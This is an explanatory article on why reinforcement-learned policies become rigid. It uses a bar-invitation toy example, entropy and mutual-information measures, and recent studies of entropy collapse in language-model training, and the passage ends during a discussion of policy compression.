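# Why trained policies behave rigidly: low entropy, simplicity and short horizons

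## Rigid behaviour and how to measure it

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and many of today's language models are trained this way. Some of these policies are rigid, meaning that they repeat one action when the situation requires another, or keep an old response after the world has changed and the response has stopped working.

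Rigid behaviour has three competing explanations. The first is that training has removed the alternatives, so the policy almost always takes its most likely action (low entropy). The second is that the policy has learned a pattern that ignores context, because such patterns are easy to learn (simplicity). The third is that training counted only immediate consequences, so nothing taught the policy to avoid actions that do damage later (short horizons, or myopia). The behaviour can look exactly the same in all three cases, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

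### An agent that accepts every invitation

Suppose an agent receives invitations to a bar, one at a time, and accepts or refuses each one. Accepting gives an immediate reward of +1, and refusing gives 0. One invitation in ten comes from a friend with a drinking problem, and accepting that one causes a harm of 2 one step later. The agent can see who is asking, but it accepts every invitation.

Any of the three causes could have produced this agent. Perhaps saying yes worked so well early in training that the agent stopped trying no, and so never learned the value of refusing the friend. Perhaps it learned to accept every invitation, a rule that is right nine times in ten but ignores who is asking. Or perhaps training gave the later harm so little weight that saying yes to the friend was the best solution to the problem the designers had set.

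A few standard terms make the example precise. The *state*, or context, is whatever the policy can observe when it chooses: here the identity of the person asking, for a language model the text so far. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. (An agent that could not see who was asking would be uninformed rather than rigid, because no policy could then treat the friend differently.) The *reward* is the number that arrives after each step. The *return* is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

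return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Accepting the friend's invitation therefore has a return of 1 − 2γ. This is −1 when γ = 1, because the harm counts in full, and +1 when γ = 0, the same as for any other invitation, because the harm is ignored.

Most modern policies compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. *Temperature* is a number that divides the scores before this step. If the odds of yes are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, they fall to 3 to 1 at temperature 2 and rise to 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5. The ranking of the actions stays the same. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero as long as the scores are finite, so "always yes" here means that the probability of yes is so close to 1 that refusals are very rare.

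The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. Suppose an agent says yes at random nine times in ten, whoever asks, and γ is 1. When the friend asks, yes is worth −1 and no is worth 0, so the agent averages −0.9. Saying no therefore has an advantage of +0.9, and saying yes has an advantage of −0.1. Language-model training often estimates the average by sampling. In *RAGEN-2*, a study of language-model agents that act over many turns, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sample several attempts at the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward.

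### Failing to respond and failing to relearn

"Rigid" covers two different faults. The always-yes agent has the first, because it can see the relevant fact but acts the same regardless. An agent has the second if it turns the friend down and keeps refusing after the friend has stopped drinking, when accepting has become harmless. It still distinguishes the friend from everyone else as sharply as before, but its answer is out of date.

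To correct an out-of-date answer, the agent has to learn again, and what it can learn depends on which actions it still tries. Policy gradient algorithms, which developers commonly use to train language models by reinforcement, sample actions from the current policy, then raise the probability of those with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one. If an action is never sampled, the agent observes no reward for it. An agent that has refused the friend a thousand times in a row therefore has no recent evidence about what accepting would now bring.

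*Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many policy gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training, and with it the diversity of the courses of action that the policy explores. Designers have long countered this with entropy regularization, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards randomness. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), a review, notes that such a term encourages exploration in classical reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from its own ongoing experience, but warns that the technique means different things in different settings.

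The boundary between the two faults depends on how the state is defined. If the bar agent's state includes a record of recent evenings, a policy with fixed parameters can start accepting the friend's invitations once the record shows the friend sober. The policy is then responding to context, whereas without the record it would have needed retraining. Language models can often adapt this way because a user's correction becomes part of their context. So a claim that a model "cannot adapt" needs to specify whether information about the change was in the model's context or could only have been learned through further training.

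### Three quantities and one identity

Three quantities from information theory distinguish these matters, and all three use *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. In bits, a variable's entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A variable whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

*Marginal action entropy*, H(A), measures how varied the actions are over all states together. To compute it, one first averages the policy over states, weighting each by how often it occurs, which gives an overall probability p(a) for each action:

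H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s)

*Policy entropy*, H(A|S), measures how random the action is once the state is known. Here one takes the entropy inside each state first and averages afterwards:

H(A|S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so its policy entropy is 0 even if it takes many different actions across states.

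*Policy complexity*, I(S;A), is the mutual information between state and action, or how much the action depends on the state:

I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)]

The fraction compares what the policy does in this state with what it does in general. If the policy ignores the state, the two are always equal, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0.

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms. Splitting the last formula that way gives −H(A|S) from the top of the fraction and H(A) from the bottom, hence

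H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

A policy's behaviour can vary only between states or within the same state. Counting how often an agent says no measures the total variety but doesn't show how much comes from each source.

One way to understand mutual information is to try guessing the state from the action. Suppose an onlooker hears a refusal but does not see who asked. If the agent refuses only the friend, the onlooker knows it was the friend. If the agent instead refuses one invitation in ten at random, the refusal gives no information about who asked, so the chance that it was the friend stays at one in ten.

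### Four kinds of policy

The two parts of the identity can each be high or low separately, and all four combinations can occur in the bar example. The returns below are averages per invitation with γ = 1.

| Policy | H(A) | I(S;A) | H(A\|S) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Yes, except to the friend | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Yes at random, nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.72 |
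| Yes nine times in ten to others, one time in ten to the friend | 0.680 | 0.211 | 0.469 | 0.80 |

Any yes-or-no event that happens one time in ten has an entropy of 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms, which give 0.325 nats. The value of 0.469 appears in the second row because the friend accounts for one invitation in ten, and in the third because the agent refuses that often by chance.

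The agents in the second and third rows both refuse one invitation in ten, so their actions have the same entropy, 0.469 bits. Logs of their answers would look much the same with the names removed. But one agent takes into account who is asking, and it earns 0.18 more reward per invitation than the other, which refuses at random. The random agent does worse than the one that always says yes, because most of its refusals fall on harmless invitations.

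Wang and colleagues divide the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts into the same four categories. They call it *diverse reasoning* when it depends strongly on the input and is highly random, and *compressed reasoning* when it depends strongly on the input but has low randomness. When input dependence and randomness are both low, they call it *low-entropy collapse*. In *template collapse*, the text varies for any one input but is much the same across inputs.

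Wang and colleagues regard diverse reasoning as the state to aim for and describe compressed reasoning as overly deterministic. In the bar example, the ranking is reversed. Each invitation has one right answer, so the agent with no randomness earns the most. The agent in the last row earns less because its randomness makes it sometimes refuse harmless invitations and sometimes accept the friend's. Both rankings can be right, because a policy that has finished learning gains nothing from randomness in a problem like this one, while a policy still in training may need it to discover the right answers. Wang and colleagues also allow that falling entropy may only reflect a model that has become more specialized and confident.

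### What the numbers leave out

Mutual information measures whether actions depend on the state, but a policy can depend on the state and still choose badly. An agent that accepts only the drinking friend's invitations and refuses all others has an H(A) of 0.469, an I(S;A) of 0.469 and an H(A|S) of 0. These values are the same as those of the best policy in the table, but the agent's average return is −0.10. Judging whether a policy is well adapted therefore requires its reward as well as the information quantities.

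A low value doesn't prove that something is wrong either, because ignoring context is a fault only when the best action depends on it. If the friend stops drinking, every invitation becomes harmless and "always yes" is the best policy, with a return of 1 and all three quantities at 0. The agent that still refuses the friend keeps its 0.469 bits of mutual information but misses a tenth of the available reward. The three quantities describe a policy at one moment, under one distribution of states. To observe relearning, someone has to change the environment and follow the policy over time.

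Mutual information depends on the distribution of states as well as the policy. If the friend moves away and sends no more invitations, the selective policy's mutual information falls to 0, even though its rule hasn't changed. Mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the states, which is 0.469 bits in the bar example. The selective agent reaches this limit, so it is as sensitive to context as an agent in that world can be. Similarly, a low figure for a language model on a narrow set of prompts may reflect the prompts more than the model.

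### Measuring the quantities in a language model

With two actions and two kinds of state, one can count. A language model has too many possible texts for that, so Wang and colleagues turned the onlooker's guessing game into an estimator. They take a batch of training prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each. For every piece, they compute the probability the model assigns to it after its own prompt and after each of the other prompts in the batch. Reasoning that responds to the input should be much more probable after its own prompt than after the others, while boilerplate should be about equally probable after all of them.

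This table of scores gives two measures. The first is the share of pieces of reasoning for which the true prompt gets the highest score. With 64 prompts in the batch, reasoning that ignores its input would score at chance, 1.56 percent. The second is the average gap between the log-probability of a piece under the true prompt and its log-probability under an even mixture of all the prompts, divided by the length of the text. The same scores also give estimates of the two entropies, and the identity holds among these estimates by construction. The method needs no second model or extra samples because it reuses what the training run has already produced.

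Identifying one prompt in a batch of 64 equally likely prompts takes only 6 bits of information, so the gap cannot average more than 6 bits before it is divided by length, however closely the reasoning follows its input. This is enough to detect boilerplate, but the measure is less suited to ranking models that all respond well.

Measuring entropy also requires choosing what to count as the action. Wang and colleagues measure the entropy of the reasoning text, excluding the action tokens. By that measure, a model could write ten different justifications for going to the bar and score high even if it decided to go every time. For the bar agent, the relevant variable is the final yes or no, but a report that a model's "entropy is healthy" may refer only to its wording.

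### Where the dispute began

The three-way disagreement comes from an exchange on an internet forum in 2025. An essay there compared entropy collapse, the fall of policy entropy towards zero during training, with the rigid habits that therapists see in their clients. Its examples included a man so eager to please that he says yes whenever a friend with an alcohol problem suggests a drink, and a teacher who answers every question authoritatively, whether or not she knows the answer. The essay argued that such habits bring early rewards, displace the alternatives, and leave the person unable to act differently when needed. The essayist was probably Skylar DeTure, who offers counselling to AI systems and whose website describes the same academic background as the essayist's.

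A commenter replied that entropy did not fit these examples very well. Always accepting the invitation is a low-entropy policy, but so is the correct policy, which always declines if the person asking has a drinking problem and always accepts otherwise. The commenter suggested that the bad policy differs because it is short-sighted, following the friend's immediate reaction, and because it is simple, a context-free pattern that is easy to learn.

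The table supports the commenter on policy entropy, since H(A|S) is 0 in both of the first two rows. The two policies differ in marginal action entropy, 0 against 0.469 bits, but by the identity that difference is entirely due to I(S;A), the dependence on context. The essayist responded by considering a changed environment instead of the present context, and the discussion then turned to whether a policy without randomness can be flexible at all.

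## Low entropy as the cause of rigidity

The low-entropy explanation is strongest in the essayist's example of a changed environment. A policy that already chooses the right action gains little from trying others, and by the time the environment changes, training may have made every action but one too rare to try. The policy would then be rigid because it had earlier been successful. This argument requires that ordinary training routinely drives out alternatives, and that their absence slows relearning enough to matter.

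### Why rewarding an action usually lowers entropy

Suppose one update changes a softmax policy's scores, or *logits*, in some state by small amounts δz(a). Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each action's probability:

δπ(a) = π(a) [δz(a) − m], where m = Σ_b π(b) δz(b)

So an action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, m. The entropy in that state is H = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a), and to first order it changes by

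δH = −Σₐ δπ(a) ln π(a)

(Differentiation also produces a term −Σₐ δπ(a), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.) Putting the first line into the second gives

δH = −Σₐ π(a) [δz(a) − m] ln π(a) = −Cov(ln π(a), δz(a))

Entropy falls when the logits that rise most belong to actions that were already likely. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and also gives the size of the logit change. For a policy with a separate logit for every action in every state, a policy gradient update with learning rate η changes the logit of action a by δz(a) = η π(a) A(a), where π(a) is the action's probability and A(a) is its advantage.

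The bar agent says yes nine times in ten, whoever asks, and now has separate logits for the friend and for everyone else. On an ordinary invitation, yes has an advantage of +0.1 and no has −0.9. The update raises the logit of yes by 0.9 × 0.1 × η = 0.09η and lowers the logit of no by the same amount. The covariance is 0.036η, so entropy falls by 0.036η nats. When the friend asks, no has an advantage of +0.9, so each logit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction and entropy rises by 0.036η nats. Entropy keeps rising until the agent refuses the friend half the time. After that, refusing is the more likely action, and further reward for it lowers entropy.

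Reward therefore lowers entropy only when the policy already favours what earns the reward. This is usually true of a language model that has learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. The covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confident answers tended to be right. A few tokens (words or pieces of words) accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02 percent.

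A neural network doesn't have separate logits for every state, so updating the probability of one action also changes the probabilities of others. Petrenko and colleagues derive a more general formula that weights each pair of actions by how much their gradients overlap. When the gradients of different actions don't overlap, the formula reduces to much the same relation between advantage and log-probability.

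### Entropy traded for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model. In every run, entropy fell sharply at first and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy on test problems rose sharply and then levelled off. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Both shares exceeded 90 percent by step 800, so the last two thirds of training added little to performance.

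One curve fits the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, so accuracy rises linearly as the effective number of choices per token falls towards one. At H = 0 the policy has no uncertainty left to lose, and accuracy stops rising at b − a. When Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training, it predicted the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same fitted curve.

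This result is consistent with the low-entropy account, in which models stop improving because they have run out of alternatives, but it doesn't establish that low entropy is the cause. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and slowly later, and two such quantities will often trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whichever one drives the other. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the relationship is universal, and they note that other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models, or with training data that the policy had not produced itself. When they held entropy at various levels, they found no relation between the level and performance, and they leave open whether an optimal level exists.

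In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a controller that switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept climbing and finished above that of the run without the controller, whereas the law predicts that it would have stayed roughly constant. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied across tests, with a value of −0.89 on a programming benchmark and values between −0.15 and 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. A model can therefore gain accuracy by reducing its entropy, but it can also gain accuracy in other ways.

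### How long relearning takes

All of that concerns progress on a fixed task. To see what low entropy does after a change, suppose the friend's drinking problem begins only once training is over. Accepting used to be better than refusing by 1 (a return of 1 against 0). Now refusing is better by 1 (0 against −1). Let q be the probability that the agent refuses the friend, and let a single logit z, the logarithm of the odds of refusing, control it. The average policy gradient update is

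δz = η q(1 − q)

A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) δz, so each update raises q by η q²(1 − q)². Rarity slows the agent twice over. It seldom samples a refusal, and when it does, the probability hardly moves, because a softmax is very flat near zero. Adding up the updates needed to bring q to one half gives

N = [1/q − 1/(1 − q) + 2 ln((1 − q)/q)] / η

An agent that starts by refusing the friend one time in 50 needs about 57/η updates in that state, while one that starts at one time in 1,000 needs about 1,013/η. With η = 0.1, that is roughly 570 invitations from the friend for the first agent and more than 10,000 for the second. Before the change, the two agents were hard to tell apart, since they accepted 98 and 99.9 percent of the friend's invitations. The more flexible agent's occasional refusals reduced its reward by about 0.02 per invitation from the friend.

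About half of the slower agent's updates go to raising its refusal rate from one in 1,000 to one in 500. An observer would see no change during that time and might well conclude that the agent could not learn.

The same equation, with yes and no swapped, describes the original training. Going from an even split to one refusal in 1,000 also took 1,013/η updates, so returning to an even split takes exactly as many updates as leaving it did. Once the agent has settled on the right answer, further training adds almost no reward, but each further update adds one to the number eventually needed for relearning.

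These figures are averages that include long stretches in which nothing happens. Cui and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, because equal rewards leave every answer with an advantage of zero. About 15 percent of groups of eight contain a refusal when the policy refuses once in 50 answers, but only 0.8 percent do when it refuses once in 1,000.

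The update rule matters as well. Under the *natural* policy gradient, which corrects for the flatness of the softmax, the logit change is ηA(a). The odds then move at the same pace however rare refusal is, and the two agents need 3.9/η and 6.9/η updates. So low probability isn't an obstacle in principle. But language-model developers rarely use this method because it takes so much computation, and it still requires estimating how well an action does when the agent almost never takes it.

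In the experiment closest to this calculation, Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using software tools, and then continued training on the other. Some models were first trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that computes advantages from a group of answers to the same prompt, and began the second stage with little entropy. They learned the new task significantly worse than models whose first-stage training had preserved entropy. This result held for both task orders, with three runs each.

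This is good evidence that something about collapsed models hampers later learning. It is less direct evidence about rigid habits, because the second task was new and didn't reverse the answers to the first. The models trained with different algorithms also differed in more than entropy, and networks can lose the capacity to learn (known as loss of plasticity) for other reasons.

### Which parts of training drive the collapse

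GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, it uses *clipping*, a method from the earlier algorithm PPO. With the usual setting of 0.2, clipping stops pushing a rewarded token up once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and stops pushing a penalized token down once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. Because these limits are proportional, unlikely tokens can gain much less probability than likely ones. On one batch, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can reach 0.96.

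Jin and colleagues varied these ingredients one at a time on the same model. The accuracy columns below show averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
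| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main drivers of entropy collapse. Their two runs restricted by advantage support this, with entropies that differ by a factor of 60. When an answer earns a positive advantage, the update for each sampled token raises that token's logit and lowers all the others. The model mostly samples tokens that were already likely, so these updates tend to reduce entropy.

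This can't be a general law, though. In the bar example with ordinary invitations, nine tenths of the expected push towards yes comes from penalizing the rare refusals and one tenth from rewarding acceptance. Language models probably differ because every token in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, including hundreds of normal, highly probable ones, and penalizing those flattens the distribution.

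Clipping and repeated updates seem to amplify changes in entropy more than they cause them. Entropy fell even without clipping, and it also fell, though by less, with only one update per batch. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, entropy increased during training, and it increased faster with extra updates. Less varied training data also tended to give lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

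Rounding errors can also reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues point out that common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps few significant digits. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, computed as the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities. Because the exponential curves upwards, symmetrical rounding errors make this ratio too large on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper limit early and penalized tokens hit the lower limit late, and both effects reduce entropy. In one task, entropy collapsed under DAPO, an algorithm whose raised upper limit should preserve it. After Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy grew rapidly on the same task. They suggest that rounding errors may also explain some earlier reports of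 collapse.

Entropy varies by a factor of 60 among the trained models in the table, while their average accuracy stays within about three points. The last column shows that the model trained only on non-negative advantages solved slightly fewer problems at least once in 64 attempts than the original model did, even though its average accuracy had doubled. The gap is small, at 0.7 points on a handful of benchmarks, but we would expect such a gap if training had removed some correct but unusual solutions.

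### An objective that asks for collapse

If these details were the whole story, better engineering would solve the problem. Several recent papers locate the cause deeper, in what training asks the policy to maximize. The highest expected reward always goes to a policy that takes the best action every time. Developers often counter this with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If V(a) is the expected reward and τ the strength of the penalty, the best policy has a known form:

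π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(V(a)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a reassuring conclusion from this formula. As long as the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and the policy therefore cannot collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Under common settings, they argue, the optimum itself concentrates on a single high-reward region, whichever algorithm searches for it.

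The two claims are compatible, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. Suppose the friend is harmless, so that yes is worth 1 and no is worth 0, and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. A penalty of τ = 0.26 leaves the probability of refusal at about one in 50, and τ = 0.14 leaves it at roughly one in 1,000. Weakening the penalty by less than half is therefore enough to turn the fast relearner in the previous calculation into the slow one. (Keeping the penalty on during relearning helps somewhat, because it pulls the policy back towards an even split.) At τ = 0.05 the odds against refusing are about 500 million to one, so an agent is very unlikely ever to sample a refusal.

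When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and the answers' relative odds stay where the reference policy put them. An answer that was 99 times more likely than the other before training is still 99 times more likely afterwards, at any strength of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that the optimum covers all the high-reward regions, and they report more diversity without loss of quality in language models and models that generate molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure toward collapse. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

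A related diagnosis appeared in a 2023 forum proposal, before most of this work. It was based on the observation that many policy gradient methods can keep updating on one kind of reward indefinitely. For example, a model might complete "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. If the baseline equals the latest reward, it drops to 0.5 after each "party", so the next "wedding" again earns more than the baseline. The logit for "wedding" rises each time this happens, without limit.

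The proposed method, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), subtracts the estimated value of the action taken instead of the average value of the state. Once the estimate is correct, the advantage is zero and the updates stop. In a simple tabular problem, the policy ends up with probabilities proportional to π₀(a) exp(reward), the same formula as the KL optimum with τ = 1. With these probabilities, the policy accepts a harmless invitation 73 percent of the time.

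The results outside the tabular setting were mixed. A small transformer trained with PPO to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move immediately settled on one strategy. Training with ACTDE avoided this collapse, but the model's behaviour varied between trials and may have been drifting towards random choice, which would mean the model was hardly learning from reward.

A commenter objected that the oscillating baseline is a standard consequence of estimating values with a fixed learning rate, and that collapse comes from updating greedily on whatever the agent has observed so far. The bar calculation supports the first part of the objection. It uses exact advantages, so nothing oscillates, but the update ηq(1 − q) is never zero and the logit grows forever, though ever more slowly.

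The commenter also questioned the goal, because an agent that knows for certain which of two options is better should nearly always take it, and a policy that keeps a 27 percent chance of choosing the worse one will keep losing reward indefinitely. One of the proposers replied that reward is a tool for shaping how a network makes decisions, and that a line of reasoning doesn't need infinite reinforcement to be learned correctly. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how likely the rewards are to change.

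### Methods that preserve entropy

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but it was hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that a weight of 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't beat the other methods. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy, but it made performance worse.

Targeting only the few tokens with the highest covariance worked better. Clip-Cov drops a random selection of these tokens from the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. Both methods affect at most a few tokens in a thousand. When entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. With KL-Cov, average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter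 model.

Jin and colleagues tried Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on their own model and saw no improvement in average accuracy over GRPO (45.0 percent for Clip-Cov and 43.5 percent for KL-Cov). However, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 71.3 percent with GRPO to 75.8 percent with Clip-Cov and 74.4 percent with KL-Cov. The benefit may therefore depend on model size, or appear mainly when a model has many attempts.

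Petrenko and colleagues control entropy continuously. Their method REPO subtracts from each token's advantage an amount that grows with the token's log-probability, so likely tokens are reinforced less. A controller doubles the strength of this correction when entropy is below its initial value and halves it when entropy is above. ADAPO similarly adjusts the upper clipping limit. Both methods outperformed the algorithms they modify, but the best AppWorld score in the study came from plain policy gradient training in the more precise number format, with one update per batch and no entropy control.

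Researchers haven't settled how much entropy is worth keeping, and two papers that compare the directions of the KL penalty reach different conclusions. The *forward* direction penalizes a policy for abandoning options that are plausible under the reference, and the *reverse* direction penalizes it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward clearly better, because it protects rare but plausible tokens without forcing imitation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse better on mathematics and suggests that forward may keep entropy higher than is useful there. The papers use different references (the first derives its reference from the current policy), so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are evidence against treating every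 loss of entropy as harmful. Whether added randomness helps training is a separate question from whether it makes a policy respond to its context again.

### Entropy that erupts

In most of these experiments, a model writes one answer and stops. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text world (AlfWorld) and on purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop). Entropy followed a different pattern in these agents. It fell at first, as they learned the correct format for their actions, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided as training continued.

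Their explanation starts from the similarity between agents' attempts. Successful and failed attempts at a shopping task share most of their steps, and the network represents them in nearly the same way, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes successful ones less likely. By then the agent has learned to produce mostly valid attempts, so these have high probability, and the update lowers their log probability. This makes the covariance in the entropy formula negative, and entropy rises. As attempts become more varied, updates against failed attempts affect successful ones less. Training then concentrates on what works again, which makes the attempts similar once more.

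The derivation at the start of this section thus covers both outcomes, which differ only in the sign of the covariance. The assumption that this sign stays positive is wrong. Li and colleagues present the cycles as distinctive of agent training, but that may be too broad, since Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy fell by nearly 90 percent under GRPO in experiments that included AppWorld's tool-use tasks.

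High entropy did not help these agents. During eruptions they repeated sentences and selected product attributes that weren't on the page. If such an attempt still ended in the right purchase, it earned a reward, so the behaviour could persist after entropy fell. Repetitive behaviour can therefore begin with too much randomness. Li and colleagues reduced the eruptions by training the network to represent successful and failed attempts differently. With this addition, the smallest model's success rate on WebShop under GRPO rose from 0 to 79.7 percent, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained about three points.

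### Premature collapse and ordinary convergence

The best policy for the bar has zero entropy, so a successful learner and one that became fixed too early may end with the same entropy. They differ in whether the policy learned the value of the alternatives before it stopped trying them.

Petrenko and colleagues provide some evidence that it matters when entropy is low. Runs with low entropy throughout training ended with lower accuracy, whereas runs that differed in entropy only during the last steps performed about equally well. Measuring entropy only at the end of training therefore misses the effect of timing. Relearning also depends on how probable the alternatives remain. An agent that converged at the right time and on the right answer is still slow to change if the probability of its alternatives has fallen to one in 1,000.

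The distinction limits what low entropy can explain about the original bar agent. If the friend has a drinking problem from the beginning and the policy has separate logits for the friend, exact policy gradient updates always raise the probability of refusal, whatever the starting policy. Learning may take a long time, but the policy never converges to accepting the friend's invitations. The agent can end up accepting every invitation only if something else goes wrong. It may stop sampling refusals before it has learned from them. Or the policy may not have separate logits for the friend, so that updates from the nine in ten invitations that are harmless also raise the probability of accepting the friend's.

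## Simplicity as the cause of rigidity

The simplicity explanation assumes a network that shares parameters across states and has no separate logits for the friend. "Always yes" takes less memory than "yes, except to the friend", and such a network tends to learn it first. On this view, the always-yes agent goes wrong because the mutual information between its states and actions, I(S;A), is low, not because of its low policy entropy.

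### The rule before the exception

Suppose the agent's score for yes is b for everyone, plus an extra amount w when the friend asks. The score for no stays at 0, both b and w start at 0, and the later harm counts in full (γ = 1). If p is the probability of accepting an ordinary invitation and f the probability of accepting the friend's, the average policy gradient update is

δb = η[0.9 p(1 − p) − 0.1 f(1 − f)]

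δw = −0.1 η f(1 − f)

At first p and f are both one half, so b rises by 0.2η per update while w falls by only 0.025η. The agent therefore becomes more likely to accept the friend's invitations, even though each one leaves it worse off. f peaks at nearly 99 percent after almost 600/η updates, then takes even longer to fall back to one half.

For most of that time the average return stays near 0.80, the return from "always yes". Anyone watching the learning curve could reasonably conclude that training had finished, and stopping there would leave an agent that accepts everything.

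This agent's preference for simplicity arises because every invitation changes b but only one in ten changes w, not because anyone built it in. Low entropy makes the exception slow to learn, because both updates shrink as the probabilities approach 1. But the other callers' invitations pushed the agent towards accepting the friend's.

### A price on context

*Policy compression*, a theory from cognitive science, treats this kind of simplicity as a sensible economy. It regards a policy as a channel that carries information from states to actions. A brain can carry only so much, so the best it can do is earn as much reward as possible while keeping I(S;A) within a limit. This amounts to maximizing

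E[Q(s,a)] − I(S;A)/β

where Q(s,a) is the expected return of action a in state s, and 1/β is the price of one unit of information, measured in reward. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero gives

π(a|s) = P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

where P(a) is again the overall probability of action a, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The formula has the same shape as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β in place of 1/τ, but the fixed reference policy is replaced by P(a), the policy's own average. The agent's most frequent actions therefore get a bonus in every state, including states where they bring little reward. The result is *perseveration*, the repetition of earlier actions regardless of the reward they brought.

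This bonus feeds on itself. Take β = 2 and an agent that so far says yes and no equally often. The formula then makes it refuse the friend 88 percent of the time and everyone else 12 percent, so its overall refusal rate is 20 percent. With 20 percent as the new P(no), it refuses the friend 64 percent of the time, and the overall rate drops to 9 percent. Two more rounds bring refusals of the friend down to 43 and then 30 percent, and they go on shrinking towards zero. (This back-and-forth, known as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, is the standard way to find the optimal policy.)

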